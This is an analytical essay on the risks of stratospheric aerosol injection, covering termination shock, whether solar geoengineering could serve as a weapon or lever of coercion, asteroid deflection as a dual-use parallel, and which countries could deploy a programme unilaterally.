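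Opponents of a cooling programme would have the most reason to attack it at the start, when it was masking little warming. Lockley argues that after a decade or so, even a country harmed by the programme would probably lose more than it gained if the cooling stopped suddenly. This would not deter an attacker who wanted destruction for its own sake.

The risk of a sudden stop also depends on the programme's design. Parker and Irvine estimate that a cooling effect of more than 1 watt per square metre would require hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, which would be hard to destroy all at once. Lockley considers the supply chain more vulnerable than a secure airbase. He is most worried about proposals to pump particles up a hose attached to a balloon, because an attacker might disable the whole system from the ground.

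A cyberattack might ground every aircraft at once. Tang and Kemp cite the May 2021 attack that shut down an American fuel pipeline and ended with a ransom of about $5 million. To cause termination shock, however, an attacker would have to keep the fleet grounded for many months and stop anyone from replacing it.

Governments could also end the programme by choice, perhaps after a weather disaster that people blamed on it. Parker and Irvine doubt that many opponents would want a sudden stop. They compare SAI to a nuclear power station, whose critics would want a safe shutdown rather than a meltdown. If several countries could spray, anyone who wanted to stop the cooling would have to force all of them to quit. This protects against termination shock, but they acknowledge that it could also leave poor regions unable to stop a programme that was harming them.

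### How likely a disabling war is

Suppose there is a 0.9% chance each year of a war that would disable the programme. The chance of at least one such war in 50 years is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, that each year is independent of the others, and that any war of this kind would disable the programme. It does not cover whether anyone would restart the flights or how much warming they would be masking.

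Tang and Kemp take the 0.9% from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), who modelled only a war in which the United States or Russia mistook a false alarm for an attack. The figure could be too low for this purpose because it leaves out deliberate nuclear wars and wars between other countries. It could also be too high, because some of the wars it includes might not disable every country capable of running SAI.

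The survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) produced much lower figures, even though it covered any use of nuclear weapons that killed at least 10 million people. The median specialist put the chance of this by 2045 at 5%, and the median expert forecaster at 1%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chances over 50 years would be about 11% and 2%.

No war between two nuclear powers has killed millions of people with nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot simply count past cases. Barrett and colleagues worked from false alarms and the steps that might lead from one to a launch, whereas the people surveyed gave their own judgements. Those with higher estimates mentioned international tensions, the spread of nuclear weapons and weaknesses in technology, while those with lower estimates mentioned the continued success of deterrence.

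Estimates of the probability of a major solar storm differ even more. Tang and Kemp cite figures from 0.46% to 20.3% over roughly a decade. These correspond to about 2% and 68% over 50 years. Researchers have few extreme storms to study, so their estimates depend heavily on how they extrapolate from smaller ones and how large a storm must be to count as major.

In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum argues that the case for climate engineering depends on how likely another catastrophe is, whether people could keep the cooling going after it, and how well they could endure rapid warming. The first two can form a simple calculation:

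p = w × d × n

The chance that a major war leads to termination shock is w × d × n, where w is the chance of the war, d is the chance that it disables every capable operator, and n is the chance that nobody then restarts the cooling in time. If d is 30% and n is 50%, both invented figures, a 36% chance of war gives about a 5% chance of termination shock, and a 2% chance of war gives about 0.3%.

If one in a thousand of these double catastrophes caused an extinction that the war alone would not have caused, the added risk would be about 5 in 100,000 in the first case and 0.3 in 100,000 in the second. Halstead's estimate for the direct effects of warming, 1 in 100,000, lies between them, so whether SAI raises or lowers existential risk could depend on which war estimate is used. But Halstead assumed fairly modest warming, and a world that needed a thick programme would probably face greater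 danger without one.

Baum and colleagues use a similar test. They give overwhelming weight to preserving advanced civilisation, so they would choose whichever option is less likely to destroy it permanently. They acknowledge that SAI might help people survive another disaster, since a society that had avoided decades of warming could be stronger when the disaster came.

### Whether anyone would restart in time

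Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than earlier writers assumed. People would have several months to resume spraying. SRM360 contrasts this delay with power cuts, which do harm immediately. Spare aircraft could replace those lost, and if several countries could run the programme, one could take over when another failed. Keeping the cooling to a few tenths of a degree would remove the danger.

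They also argue that cost would rarely prevent a restart. They assume that a very large programme would need $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. World economic output would have to fall by more than 90% before the first year's cost exceeded 1% of the 20 largest economies' remaining output. China or the United States could lose 70% of its output and still pay for the programme alone within the same 1% limit. By comparison, European output fell by 21% in the Second World War.

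Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to make worthwhile investments in a crisis. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $18 billion to $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. They expect pressure to cut costs to leave a stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme short of backups. They also expect governments to turn to SAI when warming is already severe, so the cooling might not stay small.

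The vaccine comparison is informative but imperfect. Much of the benefit from extra vaccine doses would have gone to people in other countries, whereas a country that restarted SAI would also protect itself, and one capable country could restart it alone. But Parker and Irvine's economic figures show only that a damaged country could afford the programme, not that it would still have the pilots, fuel, spare parts and working airfields.

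The two positions are fairly close. Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could end the programme despite every precaution. Tang and Kemp accept that termination shock would be a catastrophic danger only if a global calamity ended a programme that was providing a lot of cooling. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments would prepare backups and keep the cooling small, which climate models cannot settle.

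### Putting a price on termination

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, include the termination of geoengineering in an economic model of carbon prices and company values. A put option protects its owner if an asset falls in value, and they treat geoengineering as similar protection against climate damage. They call the warming that geoengineering masks "ecological debt", on which the world would default if the programme stopped.

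In their main scenario, SAI starts when warming reaches 2°C and prevents any more. It then has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, or about 22% over 50 years. They assume that nobody ever restarts it, and that termination permanently reduces the economy's productivity as well as bringing back the damage from warming. The productivity loss is:

Loss = 1 − exp(−0.0498 × E^2.5)

E is the masked warming in degrees Celsius. The loss is about 0.9% when 0.5°C is masked and 12.8% when 1.5°C is masked, so tripling the masked warming makes the loss nearly 15 times as large.

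Investors would give termination more weight than its average loss, because an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. With the strong risk aversion that Hartzmark and Shue assume, a 12.5% fall in consumption would make an extra dollar almost three times as valuable. Investors would then price a 0.5% yearly chance of termination as if it were nearly 1.5%. This would hurt companies that would lose value if the cooling stopped. In the model, the prospect of geoengineering raises the value of fossil fuel companies today by 6.5% because it lowers expected carbon taxes. However, these companies become risky investments as the masked warming grows.

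A technological breakthrough might not end the danger quickly. In the model, even if the world stopped all emissions and removed 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, it would take about 98 years to bring the concentration down from 700 parts per million to 512, where the programme could safely end. With a 0.5% chance of termination each year, the flights would have about a 39% chance of stopping before then.

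In the main scenario, people are still better off with geoengineering. A breakthrough often arrives before they need stratospheric aerosol injection. When it doesn't, the cooling prevents decades of damage before much masked warming builds up. Geoengineering can leave people worse off if termination is very likely and does substantial damage even at moderate carbon dioxide levels.

Hartzmark and Shue make the pessimistic assumption that cooling cannot be restarted, but we can learn little from their model about a double catastrophe. In their model, termination makes the economy less productive, whereas in Baum and colleagues' scenario it strikes people who have already lost most of their economy. A model that combined the two would have to make termination more likely as other disasters become more likely. It would also need an estimate of how many more people the warming would kill, which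 nobody has.

### Why ordinary warming is different

With ordinary warming, no single system's failure could cause decades of warming at once. If a war shut down the world's power stations and factories, carbon dioxide emissions would fall. The gas already in the air would keep the planet warm, and survivors would have to cope with a damaged climate, but it would be close to the one they already lived in.

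Sulphur pollution is a small accidental equivalent, because it also masks some warming. A sudden collapse of industry would clear that haze within days or weeks, much as the shipping rules removed part of it. But nobody maintains the haze to keep the climate safe, and its cooling is limited by how much pollution people will tolerate. An SAI programme could keep growing to match rising emissions, so the warming it masks could become much larger.

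Tang and Kemp describe stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) as making the likely outcomes of climate change less severe and some unlikely ones much worse. Without SAI, 3°C of warming would certainly cause damage. Masking that warming with SAI might prevent most of the damage for a century, but if a nuclear war stopped the injections, much of it might occur within a decade.

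## Whether geoengineering could be used as a weapon

A cooling programme could harm people unintentionally, but a government might also use one to harm people on purpose. Writers who raise this concern often call geoengineering "dual use", meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term also applies to many ordinary tools, so it does not explain how geoengineering would cause harm.

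### What "dual use" means

A technology is dual use in the narrow sense if the same process produces both something useful and a weapon. Elizabeth Chalecki, a professor of international relations and a contributor to SRM360's *Different Takes*, gives the example of the Haber-Bosch process, which helps to make both fertiliser and explosives. In a looser sense, a civilian project is dual use if it gives its owner skills, equipment or access that armed forces would want.

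Morrissey and Lockley, in *The Trojan Horse of Geoengineering*, borrow two measures from research on arms control. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy already use the technology. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, they may suspect even a peaceful project of having a military purpose.

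People who say that SRM could be "weaponised" may be making any of four claims:

- **Direct use:** a government could use SRM to cause a drought or a flood in an enemy country.
- **Coercion:** it could threaten to start, change or stop a programme unless others gave in to its demands.
- **Cover:** it could hide military work, such as spying, inside a cooling programme.
- **Accusation:** it could blame a rival for bad weather, whether or not the rival had done anything.

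The case for direct use is the weakest. Accusations don't require a working technology at all, and governments have already made them.

### Operation Popeye

Fear of climate weapons comes in large part from a real military campaign. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to increase rainfall over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads and footpaths that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies south. According to Reade (2024), in *Perception-vs-Reality*, a pilot project began in September 1966 and aimed to lengthen the monsoon by 30 to 45 days and, if possible, to increase monsoon rainfall by 20 to 30%. The planners hoped the extra rain would turn the roads to mud, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

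Reade also claims that the US Navy secretly strengthened Atlantic hurricanes in the 1960s and steered them towards Cuba. This is hard to believe, because a hurricane's path depends mostly on winds across a large area that cloud seeding does not control.

The press exposed the cloud seeding in 1972. Two years later the Pentagon described it to senators in a top-secret briefing, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations soon published in *Weather Modification* (1974). *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a news report from the time, says that aircraft flew 2,602 missions from a base in Thailand, and that the Pentagon estimated that local rainfall increased by up to 30%.

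It is unclear whether Popeye worked. Banks (2026) says in *The National Security Case for U.S. Leadership in SRM Technology* that it successfully extended the monsoon. The researcher Josh Horton calls the results mixed in SRM360's *Could SRM Be Weaponised?* The 30% figure comes from the department that ran the campaign. To calculate it, analysts had to estimate how much rain would have fallen anyway, which is difficult during a monsoon. Even if rainfall did increase, that would not show that fewer supplies got through.

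Operation Popeye is good evidence that a government at war will secretly change the weather if it expects to benefit. The outcry over it led to a treaty against hostile environmental modification. But Popeye is little guide to whether stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would make a good weapon, because its crews could choose individual clouds above particular roads. SAI would create a worldwide layer of droplets, which nobody could use to wash out a road in a particular week.

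SAI would also be a far larger operation. The Royal Society cites 1,800 flights a day for 1°C of cooling, a rate at which an SAI fleet would fly as many missions in about a day and a half as Popeye flew in total. Popeye stayed secret for most of its five years, but an SAI programme of that size could not. SRM360's *SRM & Security* (2026), prepared with the Center for Climate and Security, an American research institute, points out that other countries would notice new types of aircraft flying the same unusual routes, and that satellites would detect millions of tonnes of sulphate. Other countries would probably see the preparations too, much as they can watch a country enrich uranium for years before it has a bomb, and they could interrupt the work.

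### Horton's case against direct use

Horton argues that an effective weapon must do a specific kind of damage at a chosen time and place, and that SAI would not let an attacker control any of the three. The droplets would spread around the world and affect the attacker and its allies as well as the enemy. They would stay up for one to two years, so the attacker could not end the effects when the war ended. They might make floods more likely in some region, but they could not produce a particular flood on a particular date. Armies already avoid weapons with similar faults, such as poison gas, which can drift back over the troops who released it, and germs, which may take weeks to make anyone ill.

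In *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon?*, Horton and Keith (2021) imagine the United States trying to attack Venezuela with SAI. The most predictable way to do damage would be to spray only in the southern hemisphere, which would push the belt of tropical rain northwards and dry out Caribbean South America. But that belt runs around the whole planet, so the same spraying would disrupt rainfall in India, which the United States wants as a partner, and in Mexico, its neighbour and major trading partner. It might take years to establish whether the spraying had caused a drought in Venezuela, and longer to learn whether the drought had weakened the army.

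A government willing to spend billions of dollars a year to harm a rival would have better options than geoengineering. It could, for example, aim a blockade or a cyberattack at one country and call it off.

Other forms of SRM are more local but no more promising as weapons. Marine cloud brightening works only where there are suitable clouds, and cooling one stretch of ocean can change the weather thousands of miles away in ways that are hard to predict. The one exception Horton and Keith allow is that sunshades in low orbit might have military uses if operators could adjust them from moment to moment, but they regard such sunshades as science fiction.

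In *When Assessing Geopolitical Risks of Geoengineering*, Chalecki and Fleming reply that this describes an old-fashioned kind of war. They argue that rival powers now use propaganda and cyberattacks to weaken one another over many years without open fighting, and that a weapon meant to destabilise a country doesn't have to be precise. They add that carpet bombing and poison gas were not precise either.

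Horton defines a weapon narrowly, but the historical examples cited against that definition don't show that geoengineering could be used as a weapon. A bomber crew that cannot hit a particular factory can still choose which city to bomb, whereas an operator of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could not confine the effects to one continent. A more plausible attacker would be a country that expected to cope with worldwide disruption better than its rivals, perhaps because it had large grain reserves. It would not need to aim, but it would have to trust regional rainfall forecasts that today's models can't make reliably, and accept the damage to its allies.

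The Center for Climate & Security (2025) distinguishes hostile use from cases in which a country uses SRM for its own benefit and ignores the effects on others. In those cases, the country would foresee the harm but not intend it. The distinction matters for prevention, even if it might not matter to farmers who lost their rain. A selfish government might move its flights if its neighbours offered it something in return, but a hostile one would have less reason to, because the harm was its goal.

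### An attacker who wants to hurt everyone

Horton assumes that the attacker wants to spare somebody. A doomsday cult, or a dictator facing defeat who wanted to destroy the rest of the world too, would not care where the droplets went. Harm to their own country would not deter such attackers, and they might accept slow results.

The size of the programme would still be an obstacle. Niemeier and Timmreck's simulations suggest that 200 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would reduce the energy reaching the Earth by about 8.5 watts per square metre. That might eventually cool the planet by roughly 7°C, with about half of the cooling in the first ten years. Harvests would fail across much of the world, and the death toll could easily pass the threshold for a global catastrophe. But at 15 tonnes per flight, the attacker would need about 36,000 flights a day, more than 50 times the number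 of take-offs at Heathrow, and would have to keep this up for years.

Spraying in only one hemisphere could cause famine with much less cooling than spraying in both, because it could disrupt tropical rainfall. It would still take a large fleet of aircraft and several growing seasons. Banks, who thinks governments should take the military risks of SRM seriously, accepts that other countries with strong air forces could respond by intercepting the aircraft and destroying their bases. No cult could run such a programme. A nuclear-armed state might be able to protect one, but it could already kill far more people within hours with its nuclear weapons.

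These obstacles are much smaller if the fleet already exists. Suppose governments had been cooling the planet peacefully for 30 years and a hostile regime took control of most of the aircraft. It could move the flights to one hemisphere without building anything new, so other countries would not get the years of warning that a new programme would give them. They would probably notice the change within weeks and could then respond with force or with flights of their own. Spreading the fleet among several countries would make such a takeover harder.

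### Threats and leverage

Horton accepts that SAI could be "weaponised" in a figurative sense. In *Different Takes*, he gives the example of a state that runs a cooling programme and threatens to cause a termination shock by halting it unless other countries meet its demands, which might have nothing to do with the climate. He would still rather avoid the word, because it suggests powers that SAI doesn't have and encourages governments to treat one another as enemies.

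If a state threatened to stop its geoengineering flights, other countries would have months to replace them, so the threat would be frightening only if that state had a near-monopoly over a programme that masked a lot of warming.

A state that threatened to halt its solar geoengineering flights would itself suffer from the resulting warming. But Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, argue that nuclear powers regularly threaten to do things that would devastate their own countries. They also point to 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles as a malfunction. A more obedient officer might have helped start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. These cases show that the prospect of self-harm does not reliably stop governments from making threats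 or blundering into disaster. However, unlike a nuclear strike, which arrives in minutes, a halt to the flights would leave months for bargaining and repair.

People who work in national security tend to find coercion more plausible than climate scientists do. For *Scientific models versus power politics*, Corry, McLaren and Kornbech (2024) interviewed 19 security specialists and drew on notes from eight workshops. The specialists came from the United States, Canada, Britain, Denmark, Russia and NATO, and included serving military advisers, retired officers and academics. Many knew little about geoengineering, so the interviewers gave them a short description from a US National Academies report.

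The interviewees saw SRM mainly as a source of power over other countries, whereas climate scientists usually discuss it as a way to reduce risk for the whole world. One said that a country able to control another's weather could blackmail it. Others worried that nobody could predict or control the results. Several thought a state could use the threat of termination shock as leverage, and might accept damage to itself to make the threat believable. Most thought it plausible that a country would act alone, and they tended to suspect countries other than their own.

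The study is better evidence of how governments might react to SRM than of what SRM could physically do. SAI does not offer the control over weather that blackmail would require. The interviewers asked about emerging technologies in general just before asking about SRM, and people who have just discussed bioweapons and autonomous weapons may be more inclined to see SRM as a weapon too. Corry and colleagues found their interviewees through contacts in Arctic security, and they acknowledge that the sample is small and unrepresentative and includes no one from China. They conducted the Russian interviews before the invasion of Ukraine.

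These reactions would matter even if they were based on a mistake about the physics, because a government that believes a rival is building a climate weapon may start building one too. More reassuringly, one American interviewee said that in war games, scientists turn to geoengineering early, while military players avoid it until it looks like a solution to the security problems caused by severe climate change.

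### Cover for military work

Aircraft built for SAI could be used for spying without any control over the climate, so Horton's claim that SAI is not dual use is fair only in the narrow sense. An efficient programme would need aircraft able to carry heavy loads to about 20 km, far above airliners and close to the operating height of the American U-2 spy plane. Morrissey and Lockley warn that other countries might see these aircraft, or the ones that monitored the droplets, as a threat to their airspace or a way to gather intelligence. The bases would also be attractive targets for sabotage and espionage.

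Almost all of Corry and colleagues' interviewees expected SRM to arouse this kind of suspicion. One compared SRM to technology for clearing debris from orbit, which its owner could also use to disable satellites while denying any hostile purpose. Another asked whether geoengineering might lead a country to invoke NATO's mutual defence clause, and whether anyone would know if it was an act of war.

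SRM360 and the Center for Climate and Security describe an imaginary scenario set in the 2030s in which the United States, Canada and China start a stratospheric aerosol injection programme in the far north, and troops arrive to protect the airbases. Russia objects to both the troops and the return of the sea ice.

Research can also be dual use. Möller and Young note that some modellers now use fast, simplified climate models to explore badly designed or erratic programmes. Their results could persuade governments to regulate the technology, but could also help someone design a hostile programme.

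### The argument over China

Banks's paper, published in February 2026, is the most detailed recent case for worrying about China in particular. Banks runs the American Council for Capital Formation, a Washington policy group, and he is advocating for the United States to take the lead in SRM research and rule-making before China does.

He bases his concern on three facts about China:

- It has the world's largest weather modification programme, which he says covers 5.5 million square kilometres.
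- Its scientists are studying SAI.
- Its policy of "military-civil fusion" is designed to turn civilian research to military use.

Banks concedes that SRM is currently blunt and unreliable compared with ordinary weapons, but he thinks artificial intelligence could change this by improving forecasts and adjusting the spraying as conditions shift, so that an attacker could reduce rainfall over enemy farmland while limiting the damage at home. He calls such scenarios largely "what ifs".

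Better forecasts would help an attacker less than Banks suggests. Even with a perfect forecast, the operators would know where the wind would carry the droplets but could not keep them above one country for a growing season. His evidence about China is also ambiguous, because a government that only wanted to protect its own farmers would want the same information. One of the studies he cites modelled SAI's effects on rainfall within China, and found less extreme rain in the east but a risk of worse droughts in the north.

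Sikorsky and Talati (2026), in *Reframing the Conversation on Climate Intervention and Security*, similarly criticise Banks and a second policy brief, by SilverLining and the Joseph Rainey Center, which calls for American "weather sovereignty". They say both offer almost no concrete evidence that China intends to attack anyone's weather. A large cloud-seeding programme does not show that China plans to wreck American harvests, and China has an obvious peaceful motive, because its northern farmland is short of water. They also fear that the warnings could persuade China that the United States sees atmospheric research as a contest, and so start the arms race that both groups want to avoid.

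Sikorsky and Talati support many of the practical recommendations, including better monitoring of the atmosphere. They acknowledge that the United States probably could not confidently identify deliberate interference with the atmosphere. This seems to conflict with SRM360's briefing, which the institute Sikorsky directs helped prepare, and which claims that a large programme would be easy to detect. Both statements can be true if a fleet is difficult to hide but it is even harder to prove that the fleet caused a particular drought. Small interventions might also escape notice, though they would do much less damage.

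Möller and Young are more sympathetic to the security view. They note that members of the US Congress have often used hearings on SRM to ask what rival powers are doing, and that a British security think tank has suggested Russia might use SAI for disruption. They want researchers to start by assuming that states compete. Their evidence supports studying hostile scenarios, but it doesn't show that any government is preparing one.

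### Blame without an attack

In 2010, rumours spread in Russia that experimental American "climate weapons" had caused heatwaves and forest fires. Corry and colleagues report that in March 2023 Russian media alleged that the United States planned to use SRM to undermine Russian farming. Banks writes that people in India wondered whether Chinese cloud seeding had contributed to flash floods in Ladakh in July 2023, but says there is no evidence that it did.

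A real SAI programme would make such stories more believable, because droughts and storms would continue to happen in an atmosphere that somebody had altered. False stories can spread within hours, but Cynthia Scharf, a former United Nations climate official who also contributed to *Different Takes*, notes that scientists could need a decade or longer to work out how a programme had changed the climate.

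SRM360 and the Center for Climate and Security imagine such a dispute in the 2040s. A few years after a broad coalition starts SAI, an unprecedented drought hits northern India and Pakistan. Nobody can prove whether the programme caused the drought, but the two nuclear-armed rivals jointly blame it and demand that it stop, although it is helping people elsewhere.

An accusation is therefore more likely to lead to a global catastrophe than a climate attack is. It could contribute to a war between nuclear powers even if the spraying had done no harm, and that war might ground the aircraft and bring back the warming that the spraying had masked. But none of the accusations above led to fighting, and countries that quarrel over a drought do not usually go to war. Publishing flight records and measurements could make some false claims easier to refute, but would not convince people who already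 distrust the government publishing them.

### Asteroid deflection

Asteroid deflection is a clearer example of dual use, because anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth can, in principle, use the same method to push a harmless one onto such a course. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described this problem in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) and argued that building this ability too early could create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

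Their argument depends on how rare large impacts are. An asteroid at least 1 km across, big enough to cause a global catastrophe, hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. The risk of extinction is much smaller, and in *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century. A deflection system that removed that risk entirely would still make humanity less safe if it added a two-in-a-million chance that somebody would use it to cause our extinction. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

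One reply is that attacking the Earth with an asteroid would be harder than defending it from one. To make an asteroid miss, defenders need to shift its path by about the Earth's radius (6,400 km). With ten years' warning, that takes a change in speed of around 1 cm per second. An asteroid on course to pass at the Moon's distance would need a push about 60 times as large to hit us. An attacker would also have to steer much more accurately, since almost any path that misses the Earth is good enough for a defender.

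However, attackers would have more asteroids to choose from. For every asteroid that hits the Earth, a few thousand of similar size pass closer than the Moon. Someone able to move a 1 km asteroid that far might have an opportunity every couple of centuries, rather than every 500,000 years.

Present technology is nowhere near able to steer a large asteroid into Earth. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m wide, and changed its speed by less than 3 mm per second. A 1 km asteroid would be about 300 times as heavy, so the same collision would change its speed by about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. Moving something that large would probably take nuclear explosives, and a state that had them could attack its enemies much more quickly with missiles. Astronomers might also spot the change of course years before the impact, giving other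 countries time to deflect the asteroid, if they had the means.

These replies resemble Horton's case against SAI as a weapon, since both kinds of attack would be slow, hard to aim and inferior to existing weapons. They are weaker against someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. An SAI attacker would have to keep thousands of flights going every day for years while everyone else tried to stop them. An attacker using an asteroid would have nothing left to do once it was on course, and it would hit unless other people stopped it.

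Even a well-meant attempt to deflect an asteroid could put new people in danger. The former astronaut Russell Schweickart has pointed out that a gradual push would move the predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface before moving it off the planet. If the mission failed halfway, the asteroid might hit a country that had not been in its path. As with rainfall under SAI, operators trying to protect people would also be choosing who bore the risk of failure.

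## Who could act alone, and how others might respond

A government could endanger the world without meaning to if it cooled the planet to protect its own people from heat and didn't consult other countries. It might choose too high a dose or provoke other countries into retaliating. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* describes acting alone in this way as a serious and long-standing concern because it could destabilise world politics. The danger depends on how many actors have the means to start and what everyone else could do about it.

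### Too little cutting, too much cooling

Countries free ride on each other's emissions cuts. Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $50 and prevents $100 of damage around the world. The cut is worth making, but a country that bears 5% of the world's climate damage gets back only $5, so it leaves the job to others. If every country reasons this way, the world cuts too little.

Cheap cooling reverses the incentive. Suppose an SAI programme costs $20 billion a year and prevents $1 trillion of damage. The same country now gains $50 billion, more than the whole cost, so it can act alone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. Whoever wants the most cooling can set the level for everyone, because countries that want less have no cheap way to undo any of it.

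Take four countries of equal size, and let the harm to each be the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets:

| Country | Cooling it wants | Harm with no cooling | Harm with 1°C | Harm with 2.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 1 | 6.25 |
| B | 0.5°C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| C | 1°C | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| D | 2.5°C | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Total | | 7.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

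The group does best with 1°C of cooling, but D will spray until it gets 2.5°C. If C has already supplied the first degree, D will add the other 1.5°C. The group ends up worse off than if nobody had cooled the planet.

That result depends on how much the countries' preferred levels of cooling differ. If they wanted 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2°C of cooling, the total harm would be about 1.9 at D's preferred level, compared with 8.7 for no cooling. Free driving would then be a minor problem. Real governments may disagree by more. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, cites research suggesting that India, Brazil and Indonesia would prefer less sunlight, probably at the expense of Germany, Britain, Canada and Russia.

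D would also have reasons to hold back. Its own farmers might lose rain, and other countries could punish it. Lehmann objects that Weitzman's model leaves out both sanctions and attempts to cancel the cooling. Economists have since built other models, and *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026) surveys them to find out when free driving occurs.

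### The unilateralist's curse

Countries could also end up with too much cooling if they all wanted the same thing. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how, and called it the unilateralist's curse. Imagine ten governments that could each start SAI and that all care equally about the whole world. Suppose that starting would be a mistake, and that each government has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it wise. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

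P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%

Each of the ten governments gets the answer right 95% of the time, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic government rather than their average view. The chance that at least one gets it wrong would be about 10% with two governments and 83% with 35. It would also grow if each new set of leaders reconsidered the question.

Governments read the same scientific reports and rely on the same few climate models, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. If all ten always erred together, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 5%, but no government would be left to object when they did err.

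A government that sees nine others holding back has reason to doubt its own judgement, and Bostrom and his co-authors argue that it should take that reason seriously. But a government that sees a rival start might hurry to join in.

The 5% figure would also vary between governments. One whose people were dying in heatwaves would be readier to act, and it might be putting its own people first rather than making a mistake. That would be free driving, which can happen even when everyone fully understands the consequences, whereas the unilateralist's curse can occur even when everyone has the same goals.

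Some governments might also use geoengineering to compete with other countries. Horton (2026) argues in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* that a large, conspicuous programme could signal a country's power, and that competition for status would make bigger programmes more likely. Lazard sees states and companies increasingly treating geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic advantage. A government that ran a programme for prestige would have little reason to heed its neighbours' scientific doubts.

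### Which countries have the means

If money were the only obstacle, dozens of countries could act alone. De Bolle and Kolemen (2024), in *Counter-Geoengineering*, cite an estimate of $3.5 billion to prepare a geoengineering programme and about $2.25 billion a year to run it. Gernot Wagner notes in *Geoengineering: The Gamble* that around 35 countries have military budgets of at least $5 billion. *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article from the corporate governance institute ECGI, also concludes that many countries could afford to act alone.

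Building the aircraft is harder than paying for them. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme that would make the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. They regard this as extreme and advise against it, because it would cool the planet by about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. They studied it because some influential commentators have proposed something similar.

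Such a programme would release one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year over the tropics and subtropics. It would need from just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft that can carry heavy loads and keep their engines running at high altitude, and no such aircraft exists. Horton and colleagues found ten countries whose companies could build the airframes or the engines: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

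The operators would also need airbases on both sides of the equator, but this rules out few of the ten countries. Six already have access to suitable bases, though Russia's access depends partly on its position in Syria and Africa. India may be close enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada have no suitable bases, but Horton and colleagues think they could conceivably use their wealth and influence to get some in future.

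A polar programme might need aircraft that are less specialised, because the stratosphere begins lower near the poles. Wake Smith, one of the study's co-authors, described such a plan in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). One fleet could serve both poles, since each needs shade only during its own summer. But the plan would double the size of airports such as Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage and add new ones in Chile and Argentina, at an extra cost of about $15 billion. Smith concluded that only the largest economies could afford it. It would also be hard for one country to carry out alone, since those airports are in five countries.

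The more recent *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), published in November by Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's similar conclusion that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

The shorter list, from Horton and colleagues, includes only countries that could act without substantial help. A rich country with no aircraft industry could still pay one of those ten to do the work, and a small coalition might be as hard to restrain as a single government. But ten is a better starting figure than 35 for assessing the unilateralist's curse, because a partner would have its own chance to spot the mistake.

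### Whether the superpowers could stop everyone else

A country with the right aircraft could still face determined opposition. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could carry out the 1°C programme despite such opposition, and that they could stop any of the other eight countries from doing so. Adjusted for price differences between countries, China's economy produced about $33 trillion in 2023, the American economy about $27 trillion, and India's, the third largest, about $13 trillion.

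Horton and colleagues imagine India starting a programme that both superpowers oppose. China could cut off the ingredients that India's large drug industry imports. China could also press Russia, which increasingly depends on China, to withhold spare parts for India's armed forces. Either superpower could attack India's computer networks. They conclude that India would almost certainly have to give in.

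They support the argument with three disputes from the Cold War:

- Both superpowers wanted scientific research in Antarctica. It went ahead after the Soviet Union tacitly accepted a plan to set territorial disputes aside and the United States pressed three reluctant countries to agree.
- Both came to oppose nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1963 they joined Britain in a treaty against them. Such tests eventually stopped.
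- They disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper wires into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt of wires, but the United States launched it anyway in 1963, and the Soviet Union only protested.

The nuclear case is weaker support than it first appears. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, 11 and 17 years after the treaty. France stopped with secret American help in moving its tests underground, and China may have had similar help. A government that held out that long with SAI could be masking a lot of warming by the time it gave in. Its opponents would then also fear a sudden stop, which would weaken their threats.

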